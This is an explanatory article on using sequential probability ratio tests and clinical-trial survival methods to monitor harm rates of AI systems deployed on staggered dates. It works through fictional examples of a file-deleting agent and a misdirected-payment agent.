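# Sequential probability ratio tests for harm rates in AI systems deployed at different dates

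## What does it mean to measure a harm rate while AI systems are still being rolled out?

A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical test that an analyst repeats as new data arrive, stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed it at Columbia University during the Second World War for quality control in factories, and medical researchers now use it to watch for side effects. They choose an acceptable rate of harm and a higher, unacceptable one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the higher rate divided by their probability under the lower rate. The test signals when this ratio gets large enough.

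When a company releases an AI system to one group of customers after another, its users start on different dates, as patients in a clinical trial do. On the day of a check, some may have used the system for six months and others for a few weeks. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publication *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) date the post-deployment period from when a system goes into at least partial operation, so the period includes a staged rollout from its first day. They also describe validated methods and common terms for this kind of monitoring as nascent, so most of the vocabulary has to come from medicine.

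### Three launches and one check date

In this fictional example, a company supplies three client firms, A, B and C, with an AI agent for managing files. Each firm has 1,000 users, who all start on the firm's launch day. The company counts a user as harmed the first time the agent permanently deletes a file without permission, and then stops counting that user's days. It checks the numbers on 1 July.

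| Deployment | Launch date | Days to 1 July | Users harmed so far | Share of users harmed | Exposure (user-days) | Harm events per 10,000 user-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 181 | 18 | 1.8% | 179,400 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 April | 91 | 9 | 0.9% | 90,600 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 June | 30 | 6 | 0.6% | 29,900 | 2.0 |

Deletions happen twice as often per day of use in C as in A, but the share of users harmed is only a third as large in C because its users have had just one month of use. This share makes new launches look safer than they are, because all 1,000 users enter the denominator on the first day while harm events take months to accumulate.

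The unauthorised deletion is the *harm event*, an occurrence that meets a definition of harm fixed before monitoring starts. The user-days are the *exposure*, the amount of use or time during which a harm event could have occurred and been recorded. Miles or agent-hours would suit other products better. The *harm rate* is the number of harm events divided by the exposure. Statisticians call the spread of launch dates *staggered entry*. For the 2,967 users who have had no harm event, the check on 1 July causes *censoring*, which means that observation ends before a harm event occurs. The company knows only that their time to harm is longer than 181, 91 or 30 days, depending on their launch date.

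*Cumulative incidence* is the probability that a unit, here a user, has had the harm event by a stated time after starting, allowing for other events that can come first, such as withdrawal of the system. C's 0.6% estimates cumulative incidence at 30 days and A's 1.8% estimates it at 181 days, so the two figures measure different quantities. Nobody can yet observe C's cumulative incidence at 181 days.

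The error in the simple share depends on how much follow-up is missing. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, compared the share with a method that handles unequal follow-up, using 186 types of side effect from 17 drug trials. The share was off by less than 5% on average, but in the worst cases it was too low by a factor of three. The small average error gives little reassurance about a rollout, because median follow-up in those trials was 927 days and the error depended mainly on the amount of censoring and of competing events.

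Counting harms without measuring exposure can also mislead, because the count can rise while the harm rate falls. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and applies it to chatbot conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The paper estimates that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harm rate therefore fell from about 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough because they rely heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and assume that other chatbots behave similarly. After allowing for error, the paper gives a weight of only 58.6% to the combination of rising exposure and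 a falling harm rate.

Reporting delays also distort counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on media reports. The mean reporting delay was 170 days. With delays that long, most of C's June incidents would still be missing from the count on 1 July, giving the newest deployment a second reason to look safe. For the vehicles, Abraham and colleagues could at least calculate a rate by dividing by the autonomous miles that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Most other AI harms have no public denominator of this quality.

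### Two clocks

Each user in the table has two time scales. Calendar time is the same for everyone, 1 July. Time since launch is 181 days for A, 91 for B and 30 for C. *Covariate-Adjusted Group Sequential Comparisons of Survival Probabilities* (Zhang, Logan and Martens, 2024) makes the same distinction for trial patients. It describes the analysis date as a form of administrative censoring, because follow-up stops there for reasons unrelated to the patient.

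Many safety rules also limit attention to an evaluation window, such as the first 90 days. Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, a method for building stopping rules in clinical trials, write the observed time for unit $j$ at analysis date $s$ as

$$X_j(s) = \max\{\min\{T_j,\ \tau,\ s - E_j\},\ 0\}$$

where $T_j$ is the time from start to event, $\tau$ is the length of the window and $E_j$ is the start date. The observed time is thus the smallest of three numbers: time to harm, window length, and analysis date minus start date. (The outer maximum just gives zero to units that have not started yet.) With a 90-day window and a check on 1 July:

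- A user at A who lost a file on day 40 contributes 40 days and a harm event.
- A user at A with no loss contributes 90 days and a definite "no harm within the window". So does a user at A whose first loss came on day 120.
- A user at C with no loss contributes 30 days. The check date has censored the other 60, and the outcome is still open.

B's users only just count as complete. A week earlier they would have been on day 84, and those without a harm event would have been censored.

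Pending outcomes accumulate quickly even in small studies. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* describes a trial that recruits one participant a week and watches each for 28 days. When the fifth arrives, the outcomes of three earlier participants could still be pending. Pausing recruitment until those outcomes are known makes the trial longer and more expensive, and ignoring late harms understates the danger. In large trials, Kim and Han (2026) write in *Sequential Event Rate Monitoring*, the vast majority of events have not yet happened when an analysis is done during recruitment. They therefore monitor the event rate, which takes into account the follow-up time patients have accumulated, rather than the event count alone.

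Dividing by total time has its own weakness, because it treats a day in C's first week as equivalent to a day in A's sixth month. That is fine if the *hazard*, the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among units still at risk, stays constant. But suppose 6 of the 18 deletions at A happened in its first 30 days. Then A's rate was 2.0 per 10,000 user-days in its first month, the same as C's, and about 0.8 afterwards. C is doing no worse than A did at the same age, and the company's problem would be with new users everywhere rather than with C in particular.

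The same totals can also hide changes that happen on a particular calendar date. If the company sends all three firms a new model on 15 May, it reaches A's users on day 134 and B's on day 44, while C's users never see the old one. Zhang and colleagues assume that the distribution of event times does not change over calendar time. This assumption is more plausible for a drug with a fixed formula than for software that its maker keeps updating.

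### False alarms, power and repeated looks

If the hazard is constant, the first-month explanation doesn't apply, but C may still be no worse than the others, only unlucky. The company might accept 1 harm event per 10,000 user-days and regard 2 as excessive. At the acceptable rate, we would expect C to have had about three harm events by 1 July. If harms affect users independently, chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time.

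The *false-alarm probability*, which statisticians call the type I error rate, is the probability that the test ever signals an excess when the harm rate is acceptable. *Power* is the probability that it signals when the harm rate is excessive by a stated amount, here a doubling. If the company checks C once, on 1 July, and sounds the alarm at seven or more harm events, the false-alarm probability is about 3% but the power is only 39%. A has six times the exposure, so a single check with the alarm set at 26 or more events has a false-alarm probability of about 4% and a power of about 96%. The drawback of waiting for that much exposure is that, at the excessive rate, about 36 users would have lost files by then.

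So there is good reason to check early and keep checking. The trouble is that each look gives chance another opportunity to produce an alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, set out how fast the error grows when researchers compare two equally good treatments at equally spaced points, using the ordinary 5% level each time:

| Number of looks | Probability of at least one false alarm |
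|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% level, would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Five looks at one growing data set have a lower chance, because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is eventually certain. Pocock's figures are for a two-sided test on normally distributed data, but he reports broadly similar results for other kinds. A company that checks its dashboard every day will have looked at system A's data 181 times by 1 July.

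Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look: 1.58% for five looks, or 1.06% for ten. He tried it on a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, the difference in tumour response was significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. The remedy works only if the researchers decide in advance how many looks they will take. Klim McPherson had already asked for this in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. But in a survey that Pocock describes, 33 of 40 cancer trials had analysed their results while the trial was running, and of the 38 whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

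Fixing the number of checks in advance is awkward in a rollout, because nobody knows how many launches will follow or how often someone will want to check. An SPRT doesn't need that number. Monitoring stops with a decision when the test statistic reaches a *stopping boundary*, a value that already allows for a check after every new observation.

### What a stopping rule fixes in advance

Before first looking at the data, the people in charge have to define the harm and set the acceptable rate, the excessive rate, the limits on both kinds of error and the action that follows an alarm. *Stereotactic Adaptive Radiation Therapy for Borderline Resectable or Locally Advanced Pancreatic Cancer* (Henke, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of this kind for a trial with a planned 134 patients. The right-hand column gives a fictional counterpart for the file-managing agent.

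| | Henke and colleagues | File-managing agent (fictional) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm event | Severe (grade 3 or higher) gut toxicity | Agent permanently deletes a user's file without permission |
| Acceptable rate | 10% of patients | 1 per 10,000 user-days |
| Excessive rate | 20% of patients | 2 per 10,000 user-days |
| False-alarm probability | 2.5% | 5% |
| Power | 80% | 80% |
| Action | Sponsor and lead investigators can suspend the study for review | Company pauses new launches and reviews the logs |

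The numbers used in an SPRT are partly a matter of judgement. *Design and preliminary report of a randomized phase IIb clinical trial* describes a cancer vaccine trial that set its limits at 15% and 30%, with a 5% significance level. The trial's safety committee started the SPRT after only three participants had enrolled, and it reviewed the data weekly. Henke and colleagues could draw on past experience, since their 20% is also the historical rate of such toxicity with older radiotherapy. There may be no comparable history for a new kind of AI harm.

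The harm definition probably needs the most care with AI, because so much can count as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template with four slots: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur per period? For the agent, it might read: among users who let the agent change their files, how many lose one to an unauthorised deletion per 10,000 days of use? This still doesn't specify whether a file restored from backup counts as lost. If the company decided in July, after seeing the table, that restored files do not count, C's six harm events might become three and the excess would disappear.

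## How does a sequential probability ratio test turn harm counts into a decision?

An SPRT compares two exact values of the harm rate, the acceptable rate λ0 and the excessive rate λ1. Each is a point hypothesis, meaning that it fixes the probability of every possible set of data, which a range such as "above 1" does not. After each observation, the analyst updates the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the likelihood of the data under λ1 divided by their likelihood under λ0, and compares it with two stopping boundaries. If Λ reaches the upper boundary, the test signals an excess. If Λ falls to the lower one, the test accepts λ0 and monitoring ends. While Λ stays between them, the analyst keeps collecting data.

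Wald designed this test in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The simplest case is a coin, which *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) uses to explain the test. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio Λ by 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5, so Λ depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. With boundaries at 19 and 1/19, you flip until heads or tails leads by eight.

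### Where the boundaries come from

The limits on the two errors determine the boundaries. Write α for the false-alarm probability and β for the probability of wrongly accepting λ0 when the rate is λ1, so that the power is 1−β. Now take every sequence of data that ends in an alarm, and suppose Λ equals the upper boundary exactly when the alarm comes. Each of these sequences is then more probable under λ1 than under λ0 by a factor equal to the boundary. The same holds for their total, so 1−β equals the boundary times α. Repeating the argument for sequences that end in acceptance gives the lower boundary:

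$$\text{upper} = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

These are approximations, because Λ usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. In the coin example, a lead of seven gives a ratio of 17.1, below the boundary of 19, and a lead of eight gives 25.6. This excess, called *overshoot*, makes the coin test stricter than intended, with error probabilities of 3.8% instead of 5%.

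Overshoot can cause one of the two error probabilities to exceed its limit. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's boundaries guarantee only that the two actual error probabilities add up to no more than α+β. The false-alarm probability can still never be more than α/(1−β). Boundaries of 1/α and β keep both errors within their limits but require somewhat longer monitoring.

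### The formula for a constant harm rate

For harm events the calculation is almost as simple as for the coin, provided the hazard is constant. A user who first suffers harm after time $t$ contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the likelihood: the probability of getting through time $t$ unharmed, multiplied by the rate at which harm then strikes. A censored user contributes only the first part, $e^{-\lambda t}$, because all we know is that no harm came before time $t$. If the users are independent, we can multiply their contributions. With $D$ harm events and a total exposure of $T$, the likelihood is $\lambda^D e^{-\lambda T}$, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

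$$\ln \Lambda = D \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)\,T$$

Each harm event raises the log ratio by a fixed amount, and harm-free exposure lowers it at a steady rate. The formula uses only the total number of events and the total exposure $T$, so an analyst doesn't need to know which user contributed which day. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, note that databases of voluntary side-effect reports cannot supply $T$, since nobody knows how many people took the drug without incident.

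The same formula appears in *Sequential Testing Problems for Poisson Processes* (Peskir and Shiryaev, 2000). A Poisson process is a stream of events that arrive independently at a constant rate. Industrial engineers had an equivalent test much earlier. *Sequential Life Tests in the Exponential Case* (1955) describes testing a batch of items and watching for failures while most are still running. That test can reject only when an item fails and accept only between failures.

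Deployment C from the file-agent example had 6 harm events in 29,900 user-days on 1 July. The test compares rates of 1 and 2 per 10,000 user-days, so each event doubles the likelihood ratio Λ, which is $2^6 \times e^{-2.99}$, or about 3.2. The company's limits (5% false alarms and 80% power) put the boundaries at 16 and 0.21. Λ is between them, so on these totals the company should keep monitoring. If restored files did not count as harm and C had only three events, Λ would be 0.4 and the decision would be the same.

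### A worked example

Another fictional example is a rarer harm, in which an AI agent sends a user's money to the wrong person. The company accepts 1 such event per million user-days and considers 2 excessive. It sets α at 0.05 and β at 0.10. The boundaries for Λ are 0.90/0.05 = 18 and 0.10/0.95 = 0.105, which are 2.89 and −2.25 on the log scale. With $T$ in millions of user-days, the log ratio is $0.693D - T$.

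| Exposure (million user-days) | Signal an excess at | Accept the acceptable rate at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 or more events | not yet possible |
| 3 | 9 or more | 1 or fewer |
| 5 | 12 or more | 3 or fewer |
| 10 | 19 or more | 11 or fewer |

At 5 million user-days, for instance, 12 events give a log ratio of 8.32 − 5 = 3.32, above the upper threshold of 2.89, while 11 events give only 2.62. Three events give −2.92, below the lower threshold of −2.25. With no harm events, the test would decide in favor of the acceptable rate after 2.25 million user-days.

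The average time to a decision can be calculated with Wald's identity, which the MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove. The average total at stopping equals the average step multiplied by the average number of steps. Here each user-day is a step, and the total is the log ratio. Under the excessive rate, the log ratio rises by an average of 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386 per million user-days. It ends at 2.89 in 90% of cases and at −2.25 in the other 10%, which averages 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.386 gives about 6.2 million user-days. Under the acceptable rate, the log ratio falls by an average of 0.307 per million user-days and ends at −1.99 on average, so a decision takes about 6.5 million user-days.

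These figures ignore overshoot. Allowing for it raises them to about 6.7 and 6.6 million, and its effect on the error probabilities is also small. *Sequential Decision Problems for Processes with Continuous time Parameter. Testing Hypotheses* (Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1953) gives an exact formula for Poisson processes, whereas Wald's results for separate observations were approximations. For this example, the formula gives a 4.0% probability of a false alarm and a 10.1% probability of missing the excess. Overshoot happens only at the upper boundary here, because the log ratio jumps up at each harm event but falls continuously between events.

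A fixed-sample test with the same error limits needs 12.4 million user-days, about twice the SPRT's average, and signals an excess at 19 or more harm events. If 100,000 people use the agent every day, the fixed test takes 124 days and the SPRT takes about two months on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the fixed test under the excessive rate, because the company could stop at the 19th event, which would cut the test's average to 9.4 million user-days. Epstein's *Truncated Life Tests in the Exponential Case* gives formulae for the average waiting time in tests with a cut-off.

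The fixed test does have one advantage, a known latest end date. An SPRT has no maximum length. The MIT notes prove that the probability of an SPRT still running shrinks geometrically as data accumulate, but an unlucky run can outlast the fixed test, so clinical trials often impose a limit.

### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average of any test whose two error probabilities are no larger than its own. This holds whether the true rate is λ0 or λ1. The MIT notes call the result "unexpectedly strong", because one might expect that a test could save observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other.

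Wald and Wolfowitz assign a penalty to each wrong decision and to each observation. If you also assign a prior probability to each rate, the likelihood ratio contains all the information in the past data about which rate is true. Continuing to observe lowers the expected total penalty only while the ratio is in some middle range, because outside it you are already sure enough to decide. The rule with the lowest expected total penalty therefore has two boundaries. Wald and Wolfowitz showed that for any SPRT and any prior, some set of penalties makes that SPRT the best rule. A test with error probabilities no larger than the SPRT's therefore can't need fewer observations on average, however the two rates are weighted. Putting nearly all the weight first on one rate and then on the other gives the result for each rate separately.

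Later authors have looked for simpler proofs. Wald's own first argument ignored overshoot, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that such an argument proves the SPRT optimal only to within an amount that measures the spread of the overshoot. Pabbaraju and colleagues prove the coin case without advanced mathematics by changing an arbitrary rule step by step into the SPRT, with no increase in cost.

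Some of the theorem's conditions matter a good deal for harm monitoring. The original version assumes that observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, which must be one of the two named in advance. Peskir and Shiryaev gave a rigorous proof in 2000 for a Poisson process watched continuously. It covers only certain pairs of error probabilities, but these always include pairs in which both are small enough. Neither version applies if the hazard changes as users gain experience, or if one faulty update harms many users at once.

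The theorem also compares tests at the SPRT's actual error probabilities, so the money-transfer test is the fastest for error probabilities of 4.0% and 10.1%. A test that used the whole 5% allowance for false alarms might be faster. The theorem applies to averages at two particular harm rates, not to the worst case or any other rate.

### A test that can only raise an alarm

Many safety monitors leave out the lower boundary. Setting β to zero in Wald's formulae puts the lower boundary at zero, which Λ never reaches, and the upper boundary at 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5%. The test then either signals an excess or continues.

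Without a lower boundary, a system with an acceptable harm rate could stay under observation for years, giving chance an unlimited number of opportunities to cause a false alarm. But the probability of a false alarm still stays below 5%. To see why, take the average of Λ over everything that could happen under the acceptable rate at any one look. Each possible outcome has some probability $p_0$ under λ0 and $p_1$ under λ1, so its contribution to the average is

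$$p_0 \times \frac{p_1}{p_0} = p_1$$

and the $p_1$ of all possible outcomes add up to 1. The expected value of Λ is thus 1 at the first look, the hundredth and every other. Given the data so far, its expected future value is always its present value. Statisticians call such a process a martingale, and it behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game.

Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and leaves as soon as she has $20. The game is fair, so her average holding stays at $1 however long she is allowed to play. If she reached $20 with a probability above 1/20, her average would be more than $1, because she can never have less than nothing. So her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. This is *Ville's inequality*. Applied to the likelihood ratio, it says that under the acceptable rate

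$$\Pr(\Lambda \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

For a harmless system, Λ averages 1 only because rare runs produce very large ratios. In a typical run, Λ shrinks towards zero. With exactly 10 events in 10 million user-days, it would be about 0.05.

A test with this property is *anytime-valid*, meaning it keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the company checks the data and whenever it stops monitoring. The company can check every morning, skip a month, extend the rollout or stop because the budget ran out, although checking less often may delay an alarm. Pocock's stricter significance levels don't allow this flexibility because they assume a fixed number of looks.

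In the money-transfer example, the alarm-only test has a false-alarm probability of 4.0%. At the excessive rate, it is certain to signal eventually, after an average of about 7.8 million user-days if we ignore overshoot. The two-sided test has a shorter average, 6.2 million, partly because a tenth of its runs end early with the wrong answer. The gap between 4.0% and the 5% allowed is again due to overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas use up this gap by enlarging each new factor in the likelihood ratio as far as they can without breaking the guarantee. In their simulations with normally distributed data, this shortened alarm-only tests by 3.4% to 11.8%.

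### Why monitors drop early acceptance

Wald wanted to save observations because in a factory each test costs money and may destroy the item. A company that has already released an AI agent gets observations as a by-product of use, and people keep using the agent whatever the test decides. Stopping the test to accept that the harm rate is acceptable would therefore save little, and it would end the monitoring. If the true rate were the excessive one, the test would wrongly accept 10% of the time, with no later chance to correct the mistake. Fischer and Ramdas point out that early acceptance never adds false alarms but can reduce the test's power.

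The lower boundary is useful when analysts have more suspicions than they can follow, because it lets them discard some instead of only adding to the list. Suling and Pigeot describe drug surveillance in which a computer search picks out suspicious pairs of drugs and side effects. Analysts then monitor some of these pairs over time, until they can either discard the suspicion or pursue it in a proper study.

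Dropping the lower boundary also does not give good protection against a system that starts out safe and gets worse. Suppose the money-transfer agent runs for 10 million user-days at the acceptable rate, and then an update doubles its harm rate. By then the log ratio has fallen to about −3.1 on average, because the months of good behaviour before the update count as evidence against excess harm. Climbing from there to 3.0 takes about 15.7 million user-days, twice as long as if the excess had been there from the start. The company could start a fresh test at each update, but then each test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

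### When the true rate matches neither hypothesis

Real harm rates will hardly ever be exactly 1 or 2 per million, but this is not a problem for rates outside that range. Fischer and Ramdas prove, for a class of problems that includes constant harm rates, that a suitable test of the two points also keeps its false-alarm limit at every rate below λ0 and its power at every rate above λ1. This is because additional harm events can only raise the ratio.

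Neither guarantee applies when the true rate lies between the two rates. The log ratio changes by an average of $0.693\lambda - 1$ per million user-days, which is zero at a true rate of about 1.44. At that rate, the two-sided test signals an excess roughly 40% of the time and takes longer to decide, about 9.4 million user-days on average if we ignore overshoot. That is still less than the fixed test's 12.4 million, but the advantage disappears with stricter error limits. If both error probabilities had to be 0.1%, the SPRT would average about 69 million user-days at its slowest, against roughly 56 million for a fixed test. Finding the test with the shortest average duration at an in-between rate is a separate task, which *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) calls the modified Kiefer-Weiss problem.

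For the alarm-only test in the example, the results at different true rates are as follows. The averages ignore overshoot.

| True harm events per million user-days | Probability of ever raising an alarm | Average exposure before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6% | – |
| 1.0 | 4.0% | – |
| 1.2 | 19% | – |
| 1.6 | 100% | 27 million user-days |
| 2.0 | 100% | 7.8 million |
| 4.0 | 100% | 1.7 million |

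Whether the 19% is too low or too high depends on what the company meant by "acceptable". If it would tolerate nothing above 1, an alarm at 1.2 is correct, but the test usually won't raise one. If it chose 1 as a round number and would not mind 1.2, almost one in five such systems will set off an unwanted alarm, and the company should have set λ0 higher.

The choice of λ1 also affects which increases the test can detect and how quickly. A company that fears a fourfold increase could set λ1 at 4 instead of 2. If the true rate were 4, the alarm would then come after about 1.2 million user-days on average instead of 1.7 million. But if the true rate were 2, the log ratio would fall by an average of 0.23 per million user-days, and the test might never signal that harm had doubled. Tests without a fixed alternative don't require this choice.

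## How do clinical trials count participants whose follow-up is incomplete?

The constant-rate test can use incomplete follow-up only if the hazard stays constant. To avoid this assumption, doctors often measure the proportion of patients who suffer a particular harm within a fixed window, such as 100 days after a transplant. Each patient's outcome is then yes or no, regardless of when in the window the harm occurred, but a patient who is still unharmed on day 40 has no outcome yet.

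Most stopping rules for trials don't count patients until their follow-up window ends. *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* describes a pancreatic cancer trial that monitors harms through day 90 and pauses recruitment to each group after six patients to allow time for follow-up. Henke and colleagues plan to enrol 134 patients to get 107 usable outcomes, because some patients will become eligible for surgery at the treated site, and doctors could then no longer assess the toxicity of the radiotherapy.

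Martens and colleagues designed TITE-Safety (TITE is short for "time-to-event") to use data from patients who are still in their follow-up window. They posted the method as a preprint in October 2025 and have since published it in *Biometrics*.

### From three states to one sample size

Write $p$ for the probability that a unit has the harm event within a window of length $\tau$. This is the cumulative incidence at time $\tau$. The test compares an acceptable value $p_0$ with an excessive value $p_1$. On the day of a check, every unit that has started is in one of three states:

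- **Harmed.** The harm event happened within the window. The unit contributes $p$ to the likelihood.
- **Settled without harm.** The unit finished the window unharmed, or a competing event, such as death from another cause, came first. It contributes $1-p$.
- **Pending.** The unit is partway through the window and nothing has happened. It contributes $1-wp$.

The weight $w$ is the share of harms within the window that would have appeared by this point. If half of them appear by day 40, a unit has a probability of $p/2$ of being harmed by then, so the probability that it has not yet been harmed is $1-p/2$.

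Nobody knows at the start of a trial when harms will occur, so Martens and colleagues assume that harms are spread evenly over the window. A participant's weight is then the time followed divided by $\tau$, so it is 0.4 on day 40 of a 100-day window. Cheung and Chappell introduced this weighting in 2000 for trials that search for the highest tolerable dose of a drug.

With many pending units, each at a different point in the window, the likelihood becomes a long product of different factors. Martens and colleagues simplify it with an approximation that Lin and Yuan had used for dose-finding in 2020:

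$$1-wp \approx (1-p)^w$$

For $p=0.25$ and $w=0.4$, the left side is 0.900 and the right side 0.891. With this change, a pending unit counts as a fraction $w$ of a unit that finished unharmed. If $D$ units have been harmed and $R$ have settled without harm, the whole likelihood is

$$p^{D}(1-p)^{\tilde n-D}, \qquad \tilde n = D + R + \sum_{\text{pending}} w_j$$

This is the usual formula for $D$ harms among $\tilde n$ patients, except that $\tilde n$ need not be a whole number. Martens and colleagues call $\tilde n$ the *effective sample size*. Any stopping rule written for yes-or-no outcomes can use it in place of the number of patients.

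One such rule is the *truncated SPRT*, which Goldman proposed in 1987. It is an alarm-only test with a maximum number of patients, $N$. If there has been no alarm by then, the test accepts $p_0$. With the effective sample size, its log likelihood ratio is

$$\ln\Lambda = D\ln\theta + \tilde n\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}, \qquad \theta=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The second logarithm is negative, so sample size lowers the ratio here as exposure does in the constant-rate test.

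### An example with 20 deployments

Suppose a company has 20 deployments of an AI agent and a 100-day window. Three have had a harm event. The company withdrew two others before any harm, and five finished their 100 days unharmed. The other ten are still running and have averaged 40 days each. The effective sample size is 3 + 2 + 5 + (10 × 40/100) = 14.

The company accepts a 10% probability of harm within the window and regards 25% as excessive. Then $\theta$ is 3, so each harm event adds 1.10 to the log ratio and each unit of sample size subtracts 0.18. The result depends heavily on how the ten pending deployments count:

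| Treatment of the ten pending deployments | Sample size | Harmed | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10 | 30% | 1.47 |
| Counted by time observed | 14 | 21% | 0.74 |
| Counted as finished and unharmed | 20 | 15% | −0.35 |

Leaving out deployments with incomplete follow-up overstates the harm rate. A harm event settles a deployment's outcome on the day it happens, while the outcome of a deployment without harm usually isn't known until day 100. Among deployments launched less than 100 days ago, the calculation therefore includes only those that were harmed or withdrawn. A test that records each deployment as harmed or unharmed can avoid this bias by counting each one only after its 100 days are over, even if harm has already occurred. A harm event on day 3 is then not counted until day 100.

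Counting the ten as finished makes the opposite mistake, because it assumes that their remaining 60 days, on average, will bring no harm. The simple share of users harmed had the same flaw in the file-agent example, where it made the newest deployment look safest.

The approximation also slightly delays alarms, because it always gives a lower ratio than the exact calculation. If all ten pending deployments are on day 40, the exact factors $1-wp$ give a log ratio of 0.83 instead of 0.74.

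None of these values is high enough for an alarm. If the company plans to monitor at most 50 deployments and wants a false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold is about 2.5. An alarm-only test with no end date would need a threshold of 3.0 because there would be more opportunities for a false alarm. With the limit of 50, the test signals when the number of harm events reaches 2.3 plus about one-sixth of the effective size. If two of the pending deployments have harm events the next day, there will be five harm events and an effective size of about 15, so the log ratio will be 2.7 and the test will signal. If the company had counted all 20 deployments as finished, the log ratio would be 1.85 and monitoring would continue.

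Martens and colleagues calculate such thresholds as if each patient's outcome became known only at the end of the window. The exact false-alarm probability with partial follow-up depends on recruitment and on the timing of harms, which nobody can predict. They therefore don't expect strict control of false alarms and rely on simulations to show that the false-alarm probability stays close to its target.

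### When harms come early or late

The weights are the part of the method most likely to be wrong. Suppose the file-agent company had chosen a 181-day window. On 1 July, each of the 994 unharmed users at deployment C has completed 30 days and has a weight of 0.17. C's effective size is then about 171. With six harm events, an estimated 3.5% of its users will lose a file within 181 days, nearly double A's 1.8%. But if new users are at higher risk, and 6 of A's 18 deletions came in the first 30 days, the right weight at day 30 is 0.33. C's effective size becomes 337 and its estimate falls to 1.8%, the same as A's.

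Linear weights count partial follow-up too little when harms come early, which causes extra alarms, and too much when harms come late, because a month without harm is weak evidence of safety if most harms take three months to appear.

In *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*, Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo (2026) worry mainly about this second error and call linear weights ad hoc. With a 12-week window, linear weighting gives a patient followed for 4 weeks a weight of one third. In their simulated dose-finding trials, however, the hazard rises steadily, so only about a ninth of the harms have appeared by then. They calculate weights from the accumulating data instead, and report that the share of patients who received too high a dose fell from 34% to 20%. This improvement is hard to interpret. Their formula gives zero weight to patients who finish the window unharmed,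 and discarding the best evidence of safety would make almost any method more cautious. They also assumed the same pattern of rising hazard in both their method and their simulated data.

Investigators can also choose unequal weights in advance. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial with a 52-week window. A patient without toxicity counts as 60% of a full observation after 8 weeks and 80% after 12 weeks, whereas linear weights would be 15% and 23%. The 8-week weight amounts to assuming that 60% of the year's toxicities appear in the first 8 weeks. A company with data from earlier launches could set its weights the same way if the timing of harms has not changed since.

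Martens and colleagues kept the linear weights and tested how much a wrong assumption worsens the results. They simulated trials of 50 and 200 patients in which the true toxicity rate was acceptable (10% or 25% within 30 days) and varied when the toxicities occurred. They also tested the constant-hazard rules that they and two colleagues had developed in *Sequential monitoring of time-to-event safety endpoints in clinical trials* (2025). Every rule had a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

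| Timing of toxicities | False alarms, TITE-Safety | False alarms, constant-rate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, or constant hazard | about 5% or less | about 5% |
| Mostly early | 5–7% | mostly higher, some above 10% |
| Mostly late | 2–5% | 1–4% |

Both methods give a harm-free day the same value wherever it falls in the window, but they count harmed patients differently. In a constant-rate test, a patient harmed on day 2 contributes only two days of exposure, so early harms reduce the denominator as well as adding to the count. TITE-Safety counts the same patient as one whole unit. Once all patients have finished follow-up, the effective size equals the number of patients, and the timing of the harms no longer matters.

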